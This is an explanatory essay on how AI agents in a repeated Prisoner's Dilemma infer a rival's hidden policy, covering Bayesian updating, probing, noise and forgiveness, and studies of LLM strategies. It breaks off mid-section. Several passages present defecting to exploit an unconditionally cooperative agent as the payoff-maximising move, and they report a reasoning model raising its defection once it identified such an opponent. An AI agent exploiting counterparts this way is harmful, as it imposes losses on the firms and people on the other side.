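# How rivals judge whether an opaque AI agent will cooperate or retaliate

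## Why does cooperation depend on beliefs about an AI agent's policy?

An AI agent is a software system, today usually one that runs on a large language model, that acts for a person or an organisation by doing things like placing orders, sending messages or moving money. When two agents deal with each other repeatedly, each can treat the other fairly or take advantage of it, and which works out better for it depends on how the other would respond. The other agent's policy determines that response. A policy is the rule that fixes what an agent does in every situation, including situations that never arise. Usually the policy is opaque, meaning that the counterpart cannot read it and has to infer it. The counterpart then acts on a belief, which in game theory is a set of probabilities over the policies the agent might have.

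Suppose a pump maker and a valve maker buy parts from each other every month, and each has handed its purchasing to an AI agent. Neither agent can see the rule the other follows. After the goods ship, both invoices fall due on the same day, and each agent either pays on time or withholds payment for sixty days. If both pay, both firms can plan their cash. An agent that withholds payment while the other pays gets its firm a free loan from the other firm. If both withhold payment, both firms have to borrow to cover the gap and end up worse off than if both had paid.

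The two firms are invented, but AI agents already negotiate supplier contracts, as the trade outlet PYMNTS describes in *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants’ jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) reports that Walmart uses a negotiation agent from Pactum. According to Pactum's own website, Walmart has used the agent to extend payment terms across thousands of suppliers.

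### The game and four policies

Game theorists model the monthly choice as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each side either cooperates (pays on time) or defects (holds back), without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the pump maker's payoff and the second is the valve maker's.

| | Valve maker cooperates | Valve maker defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Pump maker cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
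| **Pump maker defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs are called the temptation (T = 5) for defecting on a cooperator, the reward (R = 3) for mutual cooperation, the punishment (P = 1) for mutual defection, and the sucker's payoff (S = 0) for cooperating with a defector. Any game with T > R > P > S is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a single round, defection gives a player more whatever the other side does (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects), so two self-interested players both defect and get 1 each, although they would each have got 3 by cooperating.

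Now suppose the game is repeated, and let d be the continuation probability, the chance after each round that there will be another. The relationship lasts ten rounds on average if d = 0.9, and two and a half if d = 0.6. A player now has to weigh the extra two points from defecting in this round against what the other side may do in later rounds. Baumann (2022) explains in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* that the prospect of retaliation can outweigh the immediate gain, and that conditional reward and punishment together make mutual cooperation stable.

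Four policies are enough to show what is at stake.

- Always cooperate: pay on time every month, whatever happens.
- Always defect: hold back every month, whatever happens.
- Tit-for-Tat: cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move.
- Grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects once, then defect for ever.

Tit-for-Tat became famous for winning the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. But Baumann notes that later work found other policies competitive with it, including more forgiving variants.

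An action is a single payment, which the counterpart sees. A policy also covers what the agent would do in months that have not happened, such as the month after the counterpart's first late payment. Three of the four policies produce exactly the same payments when the partner always pays, so a record of those payments cannot show which of the three the agent follows.

A counterpart needs to judge both an agent's willingness to cooperate and its willingness to retaliate, that is, to respond harmfully because the other side defected earlier. Always cooperate has only the first disposition. Tit-for-Tat and Grim trigger have both, and an agent with such a policy is called a reciprocator. Always defect has neither, because it does harm whatever the other side did earlier, and so it gives the other side no reason to cooperate.

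### If the rival may be a defector

Suppose the pump maker's agent believes the valve maker's agent plays Grim trigger with probability p and always defects with probability 1 − p. The pump maker's agent can either cooperate conditionally, using Tit-for-Tat or Grim trigger (which earn the same here), or defect in every round.

If d = 0.9, the game lasts ten rounds on average. Against Grim trigger, conditional cooperation earns 3 a round, for an expected total of 30, while constant defection earns 5 in the first round and 1 a round over nine further expected rounds, for a total of 14. Against an unconditional defector, conditional cooperation earns nothing in the first round and 1 a round after that, for a total of 9, while constant defection earns 10. Conditional cooperation therefore earns 16 more than constant defection if the rival plays Grim trigger and 1 less if the rival always defects.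 If p is the probability that the rival plays Grim trigger, conditional cooperation has the higher expected payoff when 16p > 1 − p, or when p exceeds 1/17 (about 6 percent).

For any d above one half, the gain is (4d − 2)/(1 − d) and the cost is still 1, which gives the threshold

p > (1 − d)/(3d − 1).

At d = 0.6 the threshold is 1/2. The payoffs are the same, but an agent that needed to be 6 percent confident that its rival plays Grim trigger now needs to be 50 percent confident, because a shorter relationship leaves less time to make up for the first loss. At d = 0.5 the threshold reaches 1, and below that cooperation is not worthwhile even if the agent is certain of this.

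Economists call this threshold the size of the basin of attraction of always defect. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 subjects from 15 papers. By the seventh repeated game they played, subjects cooperated in the first round 14 percent of the time where cooperation could not be part of an equilibrium (a pair of policies from which neither player gains by switching alone) and 49 percent where it could. The figure was 56 percent where the threshold was one half or less, which means conditional cooperation was a good choice even on a fifty-fifty guess about the partner. Within that group, cooperation rose as the threshold fell.

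In the surveyed experiments, raising the loss from cooperating with a defector reduced cooperation, even though that loss does not enter the condition for a cooperative equilibrium, in which nobody meets a defector. The natural explanation is that subjects were unsure whether the other player would cooperate, though the regressions relate choices to payoffs and do not measure beliefs. Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, likewise treat the basin of attraction as an experimentally validated predictor for the two-player game.

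Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, removed uncertainty about the opponent's policy. They told participants that the opponent was a computer playing Grim trigger, explained the rule and quizzed them on it. With their payoffs, cooperation was optimal above d = 0.5 and defection below. Among the 100 students in the main laboratory sample, first-round cooperation ranged from 9.5 percent at d = 0.1 to 76 percent at d = 0.7. When people play other people, estimates from the earlier survey data show a flatter response, from about 16 to 63 percent even after 25 repeated games. The difference cannot all be attributed to the visible rule, because the comparison is across studies and a computer opponent also removes fellow feeling. Even knowing the rule, only 2 of the 100 students chose correctly in every round. Knowing an opponent's policy seems to make people respond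 more strongly to incentives, but it does not guarantee that they choose well.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) provides a smaller piece of evidence of the same kind for language models. In one experiment, the agent is prompted to expect a cooperative policy from its opponent, so the paper treats success in that experiment as conditional on favourable beliefs.

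### If the rival may be harmless

An agent can encourage a rival to defect by looking too cooperative. If the rival believes the agent either plays Grim trigger or cooperates unconditionally, then the more likely unconditional cooperation seems, the more the rival expects to gain by defecting, because an unconditional cooperator never retaliates.

Let q be the probability that the rival plays Grim trigger and 1 − q the probability that it always cooperates, with d = 0.9 again. Constant cooperation earns 30 against either policy. Constant defection earns 14 against Grim trigger and 50 against an agent that never retaliates (5 a round for ten expected rounds). Constant cooperation therefore earns more only when 30 > 14q + 50(1 − q), which requires q > 5/9. The pump maker's agent is certain that its rival is willing to cooperate, but it still does better by defecting unless it puts the probability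 of retaliation above 5/9. A subtler plan does not help, because the first defection would reveal which policy the agent faces, and from then on defecting is the best reply to either one.

For general d the condition is q > 1/(2d), and the two thresholds behave quite differently as relationships get longer.

| Continuation probability d | Grim trigger needed, if the alternative is always defect | Grim trigger needed, if the alternative is always cooperate |
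|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50% | 83% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 6% | 56% |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 51% |

Expecting to interact many times nearly removes an agent's fear of meeting a defector. It does much less to reduce the temptation to exploit a partner that won't retaliate, because the agent could keep exploiting that partner in every later interaction.

When all three policies are possible and d = 0.9, each percentage point of belief that a rival cooperates unconditionally weakens the case for cooperating twenty times as much as a point of belief that it defects unconditionally (a loss of 20 against a loss of 1). If a rival has a 50% chance of playing Grim trigger, it is therefore worth cooperating with when the remaining 50% is on unconditional defection, but worth exploiting when the remaining 50% is on unconditional cooperation.

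Cooperation also depends on the kind of retaliation a rival expects. If the agent might play Tit-for-Tat rather than Grim trigger, an exploiter can defect once, cooperate in the next round while it watches the reply, and then keep cooperating if it was punished or defect from then on if it was not. Against Tit-for-Tat, this test earns 29.3, compared with 30 for steady cooperation. Against an unconditional cooperator, it earns 48.2. Steady cooperation is therefore the better choice only if the probability of Tit-for-Tat exceeds 26/27, about 96 percent. Forgiveness has merits, especially when moves can go wrong by accident, but it lets rivals test an agent at little loss to themselves.

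*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) studies a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against fixed opponents. After each sentence of the model's written reasoning, it estimates how likely the model thinks a given opponent type is. In round 14 of a game against an opponent that always cooperates, the model's estimated probability of defecting surged once its belief had settled on the correct type. This is one illustrated round from one fairly small model, so it shows the mechanism but is little evidence of how common it is. For human players, *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) cites work by Karpus and colleagues in which people expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human, yet cooperated with it less and felt less guilt about exploiting it.

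Other results show cooperation rather than exploitation. When participants in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment could chat with GPT-5.2 before every round, their most common policy towards it was unconditional cooperation. The models in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) also generally cooperated steadily with generous counterparts. The thresholds describe what a payoff-maximiser would do, and neither people nor current models consistently maximise their payoffs. But an agent's owner can't count on every counterpart being considerate. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn that others can exploit an agent committed to inflexible cooperation. They give a non-AI parallel in the restaurant chain Red Lobster, whose "Endless Shrimp" deal was partly blamed for its bankruptcy.

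### Why the policy stays hidden

An AI agent's policy can be opaque for three reasons. Its internals may be private because the valve maker doesn't want to publish them, and Hammond and colleagues note that counterparts may have only black-box access, seeing just the agent's inputs and outputs. The policy may also change through training, so the agent that decides in June may differ slightly from the one that paid in March. Finally, the valve maker may have given its agent instructions and tools that outsiders can't see, such as an instruction to delay payments at the end of each quarter or a payment system that requires a manager's approval.

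Knowing the agent's goals would not be enough to infer its policy. Suppose the valve maker truthfully says that its agent aims to protect the firm's cash. Always defect serves that goal if the pump maker never retaliates, and Tit-for-Tat serves it if the pump maker does. To infer the policy, the pump maker would also need to know what the valve maker believes about it, and those beliefs are just as hidden. An agent's policy also depends on how it was trained. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells a 2018 experiment in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which one training method produced agents that defected continuously, while another, which took account of how an agent's moves would alter its opponent's learning, produced Tit-for-Tat. Commercial models differ in the same way. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* reports that Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 mostly defected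 throughout against extortionate counterparts with bad reputations, while GPT 5.2 often played Tit-for-Tat.

Handing over the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, would reveal more, because the pump maker could then run the model and watch what it does. But nobody can yet predict from the weights what the model would do in every situation, and trial runs cover only the situations someone thought to try. The pump maker would also lack the valve maker's instructions, memory and payment tools, which affect whether the agent pays the invoice.

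## What do past moves reveal about a hidden policy?

Suppose the valve maker's agent has paid on time every month for two years. The pump maker's agent can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, to estimate which policy the other agent follows. It first lists the possible policies and gives each one a prior, the probability it assigns before seeing any moves. After each month, it multiplies each policy's probability by the chance that an agent following that policy would have paid on time. It then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent.

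This example uses the four policies from the payment game and adds a careless one, which has an 80 percent chance of paying on time in any month, whatever the other side does. The priors in the table are invented. Both firms pay on time for 24 months. In month 25 the pump maker withholds payment while the valve maker still pays, and in month 26 the valve maker withholds too.

| Valve maker's policy | Prior | After 1 month | After 12 months | After 24 months | After month 26 |
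|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 20% | 26% | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| Tit-for-Tat | 30% | 39% | 49% | 50% | 75% |
| Grim trigger | 10% | 13% | 16% | 17% | 25% |
| Careless | 20% | 21% | 2% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| Always defect | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A single on-time payment rules out always defect, and a year of them nearly rules out the careless policy. But always cooperate, Tit-for-Tat and Grim trigger stay in the ratio 2 to 3 to 1 for the whole two years. Each is certain to pay a partner that has always paid, so Bayes' rule multiplies their probabilities by the same number every month. Policies are observationally equivalent if they would have produced the same record so far, and more on-time payments would not change the relative probabilities of these three. The good record removes the pump maker's fear of meeting a defector, but it contains no evidence about retaliation,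 because retaliation appears only after a defection and nobody has defected.

What the pump maker can learn therefore depends on its own moves. When it pays late in month 25, the valve maker's response rules out always cooperate. The odds between Tit-for-Tat and Grim trigger stay at 3 to 1, because both answer a defection with a defection. To tell them apart, the pump maker has to pay on time in month 26 and see what happens in month 27, when Tit-for-Tat would cooperate again and Grim trigger would not. It might get the same evidence without this test by finding out how the valve maker's agent treated another customer that paid late, provided the agent applies the same rule to everyone.

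### The price of a probe

A probe is a move that an agent makes partly to learn how the other side responds. Whether a probe is worth making depends on what those responses might be. Suppose the continuation probability is again 0.9 and the probe takes place in round 1. As in the earlier test for Tit-for-Tat, the pump maker defects in round 1 and cooperates in round 2. If the rival has not retaliated, the pump maker defects from round 3 on. If the rival has retaliated, the pump maker cooperates once more in round 3, then keeps cooperating with Tit-for-Tat but defects against Grim trigger.

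| Rival's policy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Each later round | Expected total | Compared with steady cooperation (30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 48.2 | +18.2 |
| Tit-for-Tat | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 29.3 | −0.7 |
| Grim trigger | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 12.3 | −17.7 |

Each payoff counts only if the game gets that far, so the totals weight round 2 by 0.9, round 3 by 0.81 and everything after that by 0.729 or less. Against Grim trigger, the pump maker gets 5, then 0 in each of the next two rounds, then 0.729 × 10 = 7.3, for a total of 12.3. Defecting throughout would have earned 14. The pump maker loses 1.7 points by making two friendly moves that Grim trigger ignores, but it has to make them because it can't yet tell Grim trigger from Tit-for-Tat.

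If a, t and g are the probabilities of always cooperate, Tit-for-Tat and Grim trigger, the probe pays when 18.2a exceeds 0.7t + 17.7g.

| Always cooperate | Tit-for-Tat | Grim trigger | Expected gain from probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 50% | 17% | +2.8 |
| 33% | 17% | 50% | −2.9 |
| 5% | 95% | 0% | +0.2 |
| 5% | 90% | 5% | −0.6 |

The top row is roughly what the pump maker believes after 24 months of good payments. In the row below it, probing is a mistake, even though the chance that the rival retaliates is still two in three and the same 24 months would have left that belief equally unchanged. The two cases differ only in how forgiving the retaliation is likely to be, and the pump maker's estimate of that comes entirely from its prior. If it assigns a 5 percent chance to a harmless partner and the other 95 percent to Tit-for-Tat, the test is worthwhile. Once 5 of those 95 points move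 to Grim trigger, it no longer is.

Even in a long relationship, testing is worthwhile only if the rival is more likely to be an unconditional cooperator than to play Grim trigger. At d = 0.99, the gain from identifying an unconditional cooperator and the loss from provoking Grim trigger are both about 198 points. The loss from testing Tit-for-Tat is 3d − 2, which never exceeds one point.

Grim trigger is a simple automaton, a machine with a limited number of internal states and a rule for changing state when the other side moves. Each state fixes the machine's next move. Grim trigger has a friendly state and a hostile state, and once it turns hostile, no move by the other player can change it back. The other player can observe the punishment only by triggering it, and by then the knowledge is of little use. A more complicated automaton might tolerate two late payments and punish the third,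 or react only to a particular sequence. The two firms' payments over 24 months can run in about 280 trillion different ways, and a policy fixes a move after every one of them, but the record covers only the one that occurred.

### What can a patient observer learn?

Kalai and Lehrer (1993) showed in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* that players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule learn in the long run to predict future play accurately, provided each player's initial beliefs are compatible with the strategies that the players actually use. If the players also maximise their expected payoff, they end up playing a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

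The simplest way to meet the condition is to give the rival's true policy some positive prior probability, however small, which the literature calls a grain of truth. Suppose the true policy is Grim trigger and the pump maker gave it a prior of 10 percent. The probability the pump maker assigns to the whole record is then always at least 10 percent, because Grim trigger alone contributes that much. Each month in which the pump maker gave the actual payment less than a 50 percent chance cuts this probability by more than half, and four such months would take it below 10 percent. There can therefore be at most three such months, however long the relationship lasts. With a prior of 1 percent, the limit is six.

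However, the observer learns to predict only the play that actually occurs. In the table above, the pump maker forecasts month 25 almost perfectly while still unsure which of three policies it faces. The theorem holds there, but it doesn't help the pump maker judge whether the valve maker would retaliate.

The condition is also hard to meet. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, shows that no method of prediction works against every opponent. For any method that forecasts the next move from the history so far, there is a policy that cooperates whenever the forecast chance of cooperation is one half or less and defects otherwise, so the forecast is off by at least one half every time. An agent therefore has to leave some policies off its list, and it is hard to explain why the rival's policy would be on it.

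Nachbar's main result is that predicting well conflicts with playing well, so two players who each include all the reasonably simple policies in their priors may not stick to those policies themselves. His example is Matching Pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose each player expects the other to show heads always, tails always, or a random side each time. A player who comes to predict heads should start playing whatever beats heads, but a policy that watches first and then adapts isn't one of the three. Two players who both optimise will therefore use policies that neither had thought possible. A longer list of policies doesn't solve the problem, because the best reply to it is more complicated still.

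The theorem covers games without a dominant action, meaning one that is at least as good as the alternatives whatever the other side does. Defection is dominant in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, so the theorem does not directly apply to the payment game, but a similar accident can still happen there. After 24 good months, a probe is worth 2.8 points more to the pump maker than continued cooperation, and its list of possible rival policies does not include "cooperate for two years, then probe." Suppose the valve maker's agent has the same beliefs about the pump maker and makes the same calculation. Both withhold payment in month 25. Each agent has now seen an unprovoked defection, which rules out always cooperate, Tit-for-Tat and Grim trigger, so the probability it assigns to the one remaining policy, the careless one, jumps from 0.2 percent to 100 percent. The best reply to a rival that ignores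 one's own conduct is to defect every month, so both agents do that from then on. Because each mistook the other's probe for carelessness, each can expect 10 points instead of 30.

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, thinks Nachbar's requirement for learning is too strict. The opponents that defeat prediction in Nachbar's argument may also be making choices that are bad for themselves. If both players choose good replies to their beliefs, such opponents need not arise, and a player only has to be able to learn the paths that sensible play would produce. Norman shows that this weaker requirement makes learning possible in many coordination games, in which both players gain by making matching choices. The difficulty remains in games such as Matching Pennies, at least when players care little about the future. This is a fair reply for players who optimise,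 but it is less reassuring for a firm whose counterpart runs on a language model, since current models do not consistently maximise their payoffs.

### Wrong beliefs that nothing contradicts

Players who forecast actual play perfectly can still be wrong forever about what would happen in situations that never arise. Fudenberg and Levine named this situation in *Self-confirming equilibrium* (1993). In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs, and those beliefs are right about every situation that play reaches. Players may be wrong about other situations, each in a different way, and these mistakes can last because nobody sees anything that would correct them.

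Such mistakes can support cooperation. If both firms' agents cooperate unconditionally but each is 90 percent sure that the other plays Grim trigger, each pays on time because it fears retaliation that would never come. Either agent would do better by defecting every month if it learned that the other cooperates unconditionally.

Mistaken beliefs can also prevent cooperation. Suppose both agents play a suspicious version of Tit-for-Tat, which defects first and then copies the other side's last move, and each believes the other always defects. Both withhold payment month after month, as each expects. A friendly probe, in which one agent cooperates for two rounds, would correct this. At d = 0.9, the probe loses 1.9 points if the rival always defects and gains 17 if it is the suspicious copier, so it is worthwhile once the pump maker sees about a 10 percent chance that the rival is the copier.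 An agent that is certain it faces a defector won't try. The possible loss is small compared with the 17.7 points that a hostile probe loses against Grim trigger, so agents have reason to experiment more freely when a relationship is going badly than when it is going well.

Knowing what the other side wants can rule out some of these errors. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine study players who use information about their opponents' payoffs to guess how those opponents would respond to a deviation. A pump maker that knew what a sixty-day delay costs the valve maker could dismiss some threats as too expensive to carry out. Such knowledge helps less with AI agents, because training may have given an agent a habit of retaliating that doesn't serve its owner's interests.

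### Labelling language-model agents

Researchers face the pump maker's problem when they try to identify which strategy a language model follows. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, trained software to recognise four strategies from sequences of moves: always cooperate, always defect, Tit-for-Tat, and Win-Stay Lose-Shift, which repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. They generated artificial games for each strategy, some without errors and some in which each move had a 5 percent chance of coming out as the opposite of what was intended. Several kinds of classifier did very well on the error-free games. On the games with errors, a recurrent neural network, which reads the moves in order, did best, with about 94 percent accuracy.

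Huynh and colleagues then applied this network to ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma games between language models. The network assigns each player a probability for each of the four strategies, and they analysed only games in which one strategy got more than 90 percent for both players. Among models from 2024, the network labelled Llama 3.1 405B as Win-Stay Lose-Shift 46.5 percent of the time. GPT-4o got that label 34.1 percent of the time and had the lowest share of always defect, at 10.2 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's most common label was always cooperate, at 31.7 percent.

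The accuracy figure comes from artificial players that always followed one of the four strategies, and the researchers knew which one. Nobody knows a language model's true policy, so its label can't be checked the same way. The 90 percent cut doesn't solve this problem, because it measures how clearly one candidate fits better than the other three. A policy outside the four can still pass if it resembles one of them much more than the rest. Grim trigger, for example, is not among the candidates, but it makes the same ten moves as Tit-for-Tat against an opponent that defects from the start. A counterpart that trusted the Tit-for-Tat label would expect to lose 0.7 points by probing, when it would really lose 17.7.

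Strategies on the list can also be observationally equivalent. In a game where both sides cooperate for ten rounds, always cooperate, Tit-for-Tat and Win-Stay Lose-Shift all fit perfectly, but the network has to select one. Huynh and colleagues therefore added fixed rules that label a game with every strategy consistent with the moves, so a single game can count towards several of the shares they report. This is more honest than a forced choice, but it means that "always cooperate" in their results includes agents that never faced a defection.

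The results seem to depend heavily on how one treats ambiguous games. In the main results, which use the combined labels, Arabic and Vietnamese prompts produce the most unconditional defection. In the appendix, which apparently uses the network's labels alone, English prompts produce the most unconditional defection and Vietnamese prompts the most unconditional cooperation. Huynh and colleagues also conclude that Llama frequently defaults to always defecting, which is hard to reconcile with the 46.5 percent for Win-Stay Lose-Shift. The individual percentages therefore deserve little weight. The researchers warn that ten rounds may be too few to show forgiveness or reputation-building, and that their confidence threshold excludes hybrid strategies. They plan games of more than 100 rounds, which should help identify strategies that take longer to appear, though extra rounds of unbroken cooperation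 would add no information.

### When the true policy is not on the list

An observer can become very confident in the wrong policy if it never considers the right one. Suppose the valve maker has told its agent to withhold payment in the last month of every quarter and to pay on time otherwise. The pump maker considers only two possibilities, that each payment has an independent 70 percent chance of being on time or an independent 90 percent chance, and starts by treating them as equally likely. After three years it has seen 24 payments on time and 12 late. Bayes' rule now gives the 70 percent policy a probability of 99.9 percent, and more data will raise that probability without improving the pump maker's forecasts. It will still expect a 30 percent chance of a late payment every month, when it could have predicted each late month and arranged a loan for it.

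In this case the record gives reason to doubt the 70 percent policy. Under that policy, the chance of seeing no late payment in any of the 24 months outside the quarter-ends would be about 1 in 5,000. An agent that thought to compare the months could find that the explanation it favoured fits badly and look for another. But such checks only catch a policy that has already behaved differently from the ones on the list.

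Suppose instead that the valve maker's agent cooperates until the pump maker has defected three times, then defects forever. The pump maker's list of possible policies contains only always cooperate, Tit-for-Tat and Grim trigger. It probes, gets no retaliation, and concludes with certainty that it has found an unconditional cooperator worth 48.2 points. It then defects in rounds 3 and 4, reaching three defections, and the valve maker withholds payment permanently from round 5. The pump maker ends up with about 22 points, when steady cooperation would have earned 30. It also can't use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs, because every policy on its list now has probability zero. Had it known the real policy, it could have defected twice without penalty and then cooperated, for 33.8 points.

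An agent can protect itself by reserving some belief for an opponent that does whatever hurts it most. In *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation*, Roman, Dennis and colleagues (2021) work out how much protection this gives. They scale payoffs from 0 to 1 and show that if the agent's beliefs are within a distance ε of certainty that it faces this worst-case opponent, its best reply earns at most ε less than it could guarantee itself against any opponent. To limit its losses tightly, the agent therefore has to put nearly all its belief on the worst case, and an agent that pessimistic would hardly ever cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

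Roman and colleagues get round this by treating the amount an agent is willing to lose as capital. The agent begins by risking a little on cooperation. If the other side responds well, the agent can stake its gains on further cooperation without worsening its worst outcome, and they argue that a small initial risk can lead to nearly full cooperation in the long run. Tit-for-Tat works somewhat like this in the payment game at d = 0.9. Against any policy, including ones it never considered, an agent is guaranteed at least 10 points if it always defects and at least 9 if it plays Tit-for-Tat. Tit-for-Tat would have earned the full 30 against the valve maker that punishes the third defection.

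## How can a rival tell a mistake from a hostile move?

The examples so far assume that every payment goes out as the agent intended. But a bank outage or software fault can delay a payment that the valve maker's agent meant to make on time, and the pump maker's agent sees only that the money is late. Execution noise, written ε, is the chance that an intended move comes out as its opposite.

Suppose both agents play Tit-for-Tat and have always cooperated, until an outage delays the valve maker's payment in month 5.

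| Month | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump maker | pays | pays | withholds | pays | withholds |
| Valve maker | pays | late by accident | pays | withholds | pays |
| Payoffs (pump, valve) | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 |

Each agent copies the other's last move, so they take turns retaliating and average 2.5 points a month instead of 3. A second accident may restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. Over a long relationship, all four combinations of moves become equally common, and each agent averages 2.25 points, the same as if both chose at random. A lower noise rate only delays this. If 1 percent of payments misfire, the first accident comes after about 50 months on average. Molander (1985) showed in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* that Tit-for-Tat's performance deteriorates drastically even at arbitrarily low noise levels.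 Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar found in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction* that errors also reduced cooperation among people whose partner followed strict Tit-for-Tat.

Grim trigger does even worse. As *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) points out, noise in the other player's moves will inevitably switch it to permanent defection.

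### Forgiving a fixed share of defections

Molander's remedy is to cooperate some of the time regardless of what the other side did. Generous Tit-for-Tat always cooperates after the other side cooperates, and cooperates with a fixed probability f after the other side defects. In the table above, this rule would have given the pump maker a chance to end the feud in month 6, and the valve maker the same chance in month 7.

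The value of f must be low enough to make defection unattractive. A rival that defects once gains 2 points immediately and loses 3 the next month if the agent retaliates, which happens with probability 1 − f. A very patient rival gains nothing by defecting once if 3(1 − f) is at least 2, so f can be at most 1/3. Defecting every month would earn that rival 1 + 4f points a month, which is less than 3 if f is below 1/2. The documentation of egttools, a software library for game theory, sets f at the smaller of these two limits, which is 1/3 with these payoffs. At a continuation probability of 0.9, the limit drops to about 0.26 because the rival cares less about next month.

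With f = 1/3, an accident leads to two retaliations on average before someone forgives. At 5 percent noise, two such agents average 2.86 points a month. Even two unconditional cooperators would average only 2.95, because some of their payments would also go wrong.

An agent can also use what it knows about its own errors. In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared generosity with contrition, which means accepting retaliation for one's own accident without striking back. A contrite valve maker would pay in month 7, and the feud would end after one retaliation. Wu and Axelrod found generosity highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise, and contrition even better at restoring cooperation among players that had adapted.

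When both sides move at once, Win-Stay Lose-Shift also recovers quickly from an accident, as both players defect for one round and then cooperate. But Neill (2001), in *Optimality Under Noise*, shows that two such players get stuck in a six-turn cycle if they move alternately, so a policy that works when two firms pay invoices on the same day may fail when they pay in turn. Forgiveness also fails if errors are too frequent. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* considers a game in which a player who cooperates loses c and gives the other player b. In that game, strategies can sustain cooperation only if the error rate is below (1 − c/b)/2, which is one third when b is three times c.

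### Inferring what the other side meant

Generous Tit-for-Tat forgives a late payment at the same rate whether it follows two years of on-time payments or a string of other late ones. In *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, Mahadew and Shock (2026) studied an agent that uses the record to decide. The agent can't see its opponent's intentions, only moves that sometimes differ from what the opponent intended. It uses Bayes' rule to estimate the intention behind a move, and it learns from experience how the opponent's intentions change from one round to the next.

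Let p be the probability, before this month's payment is due, that the valve maker intends to pay. If the payment is late, there are two explanations. The valve maker meant to pay and the payment misfired, which has probability pε, or it meant to withhold and did so, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − ε). Therefore

P(meant to pay, given late) = pε / [pε + (1 − p)(1 − ε)].

An accident is the likelier explanation when pε > (1 − p)(1 − ε). Multiplying out the right-hand side gives 1 − p − ε + pε, and the pε terms cancel, which leaves

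p > 1 − ε.

At 10 percent noise, the pump maker attributes a late payment to error only if it was already more than 90 percent sure of the valve maker's good intentions. The probability that the late payment was an accident is 68 percent if the pump maker was 95 percent sure, but only 39 percent if it was 85 percent sure. Forgiveness is harder to justify when the payment system is more reliable. At 1 percent noise, the pump maker would need to have been 99 percent sure.

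The rule picks the more likely explanation, but acting on that explanation may not lead to the best outcome. A firm that would lose a lot from a feud might sensibly overlook a late payment that was probably deliberate.

Mahadew and Shock extend the rule to a window of h rounds. They compare the hypothesis that the opponent intended to cooperate throughout, which has prior probability p^h, with a hostile hypothesis that gets the remaining 1 − p^h. If the opponent is cooperative, each observed defection has probability ε and each observed cooperation 1 − ε. For a hostile opponent the two are reversed. After k defections in h rounds, the odds in favour of the cooperative hypothesis are

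[p^h / (1 − p^h)] × [(1 − ε)/ε]^(h − 2k).

The agent forgives while these odds exceed 1. Solving for k gives the largest number of defections it will attribute to noise, where the half-brackets mean rounding down:

k* = ⌊ ½ ( h + ln[p^h / (1 − p^h)] / ln[(1 − ε)/ε] ) ⌋

Suppose there are h = 5 rounds, the chance of a cooperative intention in each round is p = 0.95, and the error rate is ε = 0.1. The chance of five cooperative intentions in a row is 0.95^5, or 0.774, so the prior odds of innocence are 3.42 to 1. The formula gives ½(5 + ln 3.42 / ln 9) = ½(5 + 1.23/2.20) = 2.78, so the agent tolerates up to two defections in five rounds. The odds of innocence are about 31 to 1 after two defections and 0.38 to 1 after three.

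These odds are too favorable to the opponent because, under the hostile hypothesis, it meant to defect in all five rounds. An opponent that defected once deliberately and once by accident fits neither hypothesis. If the agent allows for such mixtures in this example, the chance that both defections were accidents falls to 45 percent, and the agent should tolerate only one defection. Mahadew and Shock also find that allowing for mixtures lowers the limit by at most one. They argue that the limit doesn't change in conditions where cooperation still works, but at 10 percent noise their formula gives a limit of two, and the calculation that includes mixtures gives one.

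### How the inferring agents performed

Mahadew and Shock tested the agent with the same payoffs as the payment game. They ran 5,000-round matches at noise levels from 0 to 0.25, repeating each condition with 30 random seeds. The agent chose its moves for both the points and the information it expected to gain. They compared it with an otherwise similar agent that took every observed move at face value.

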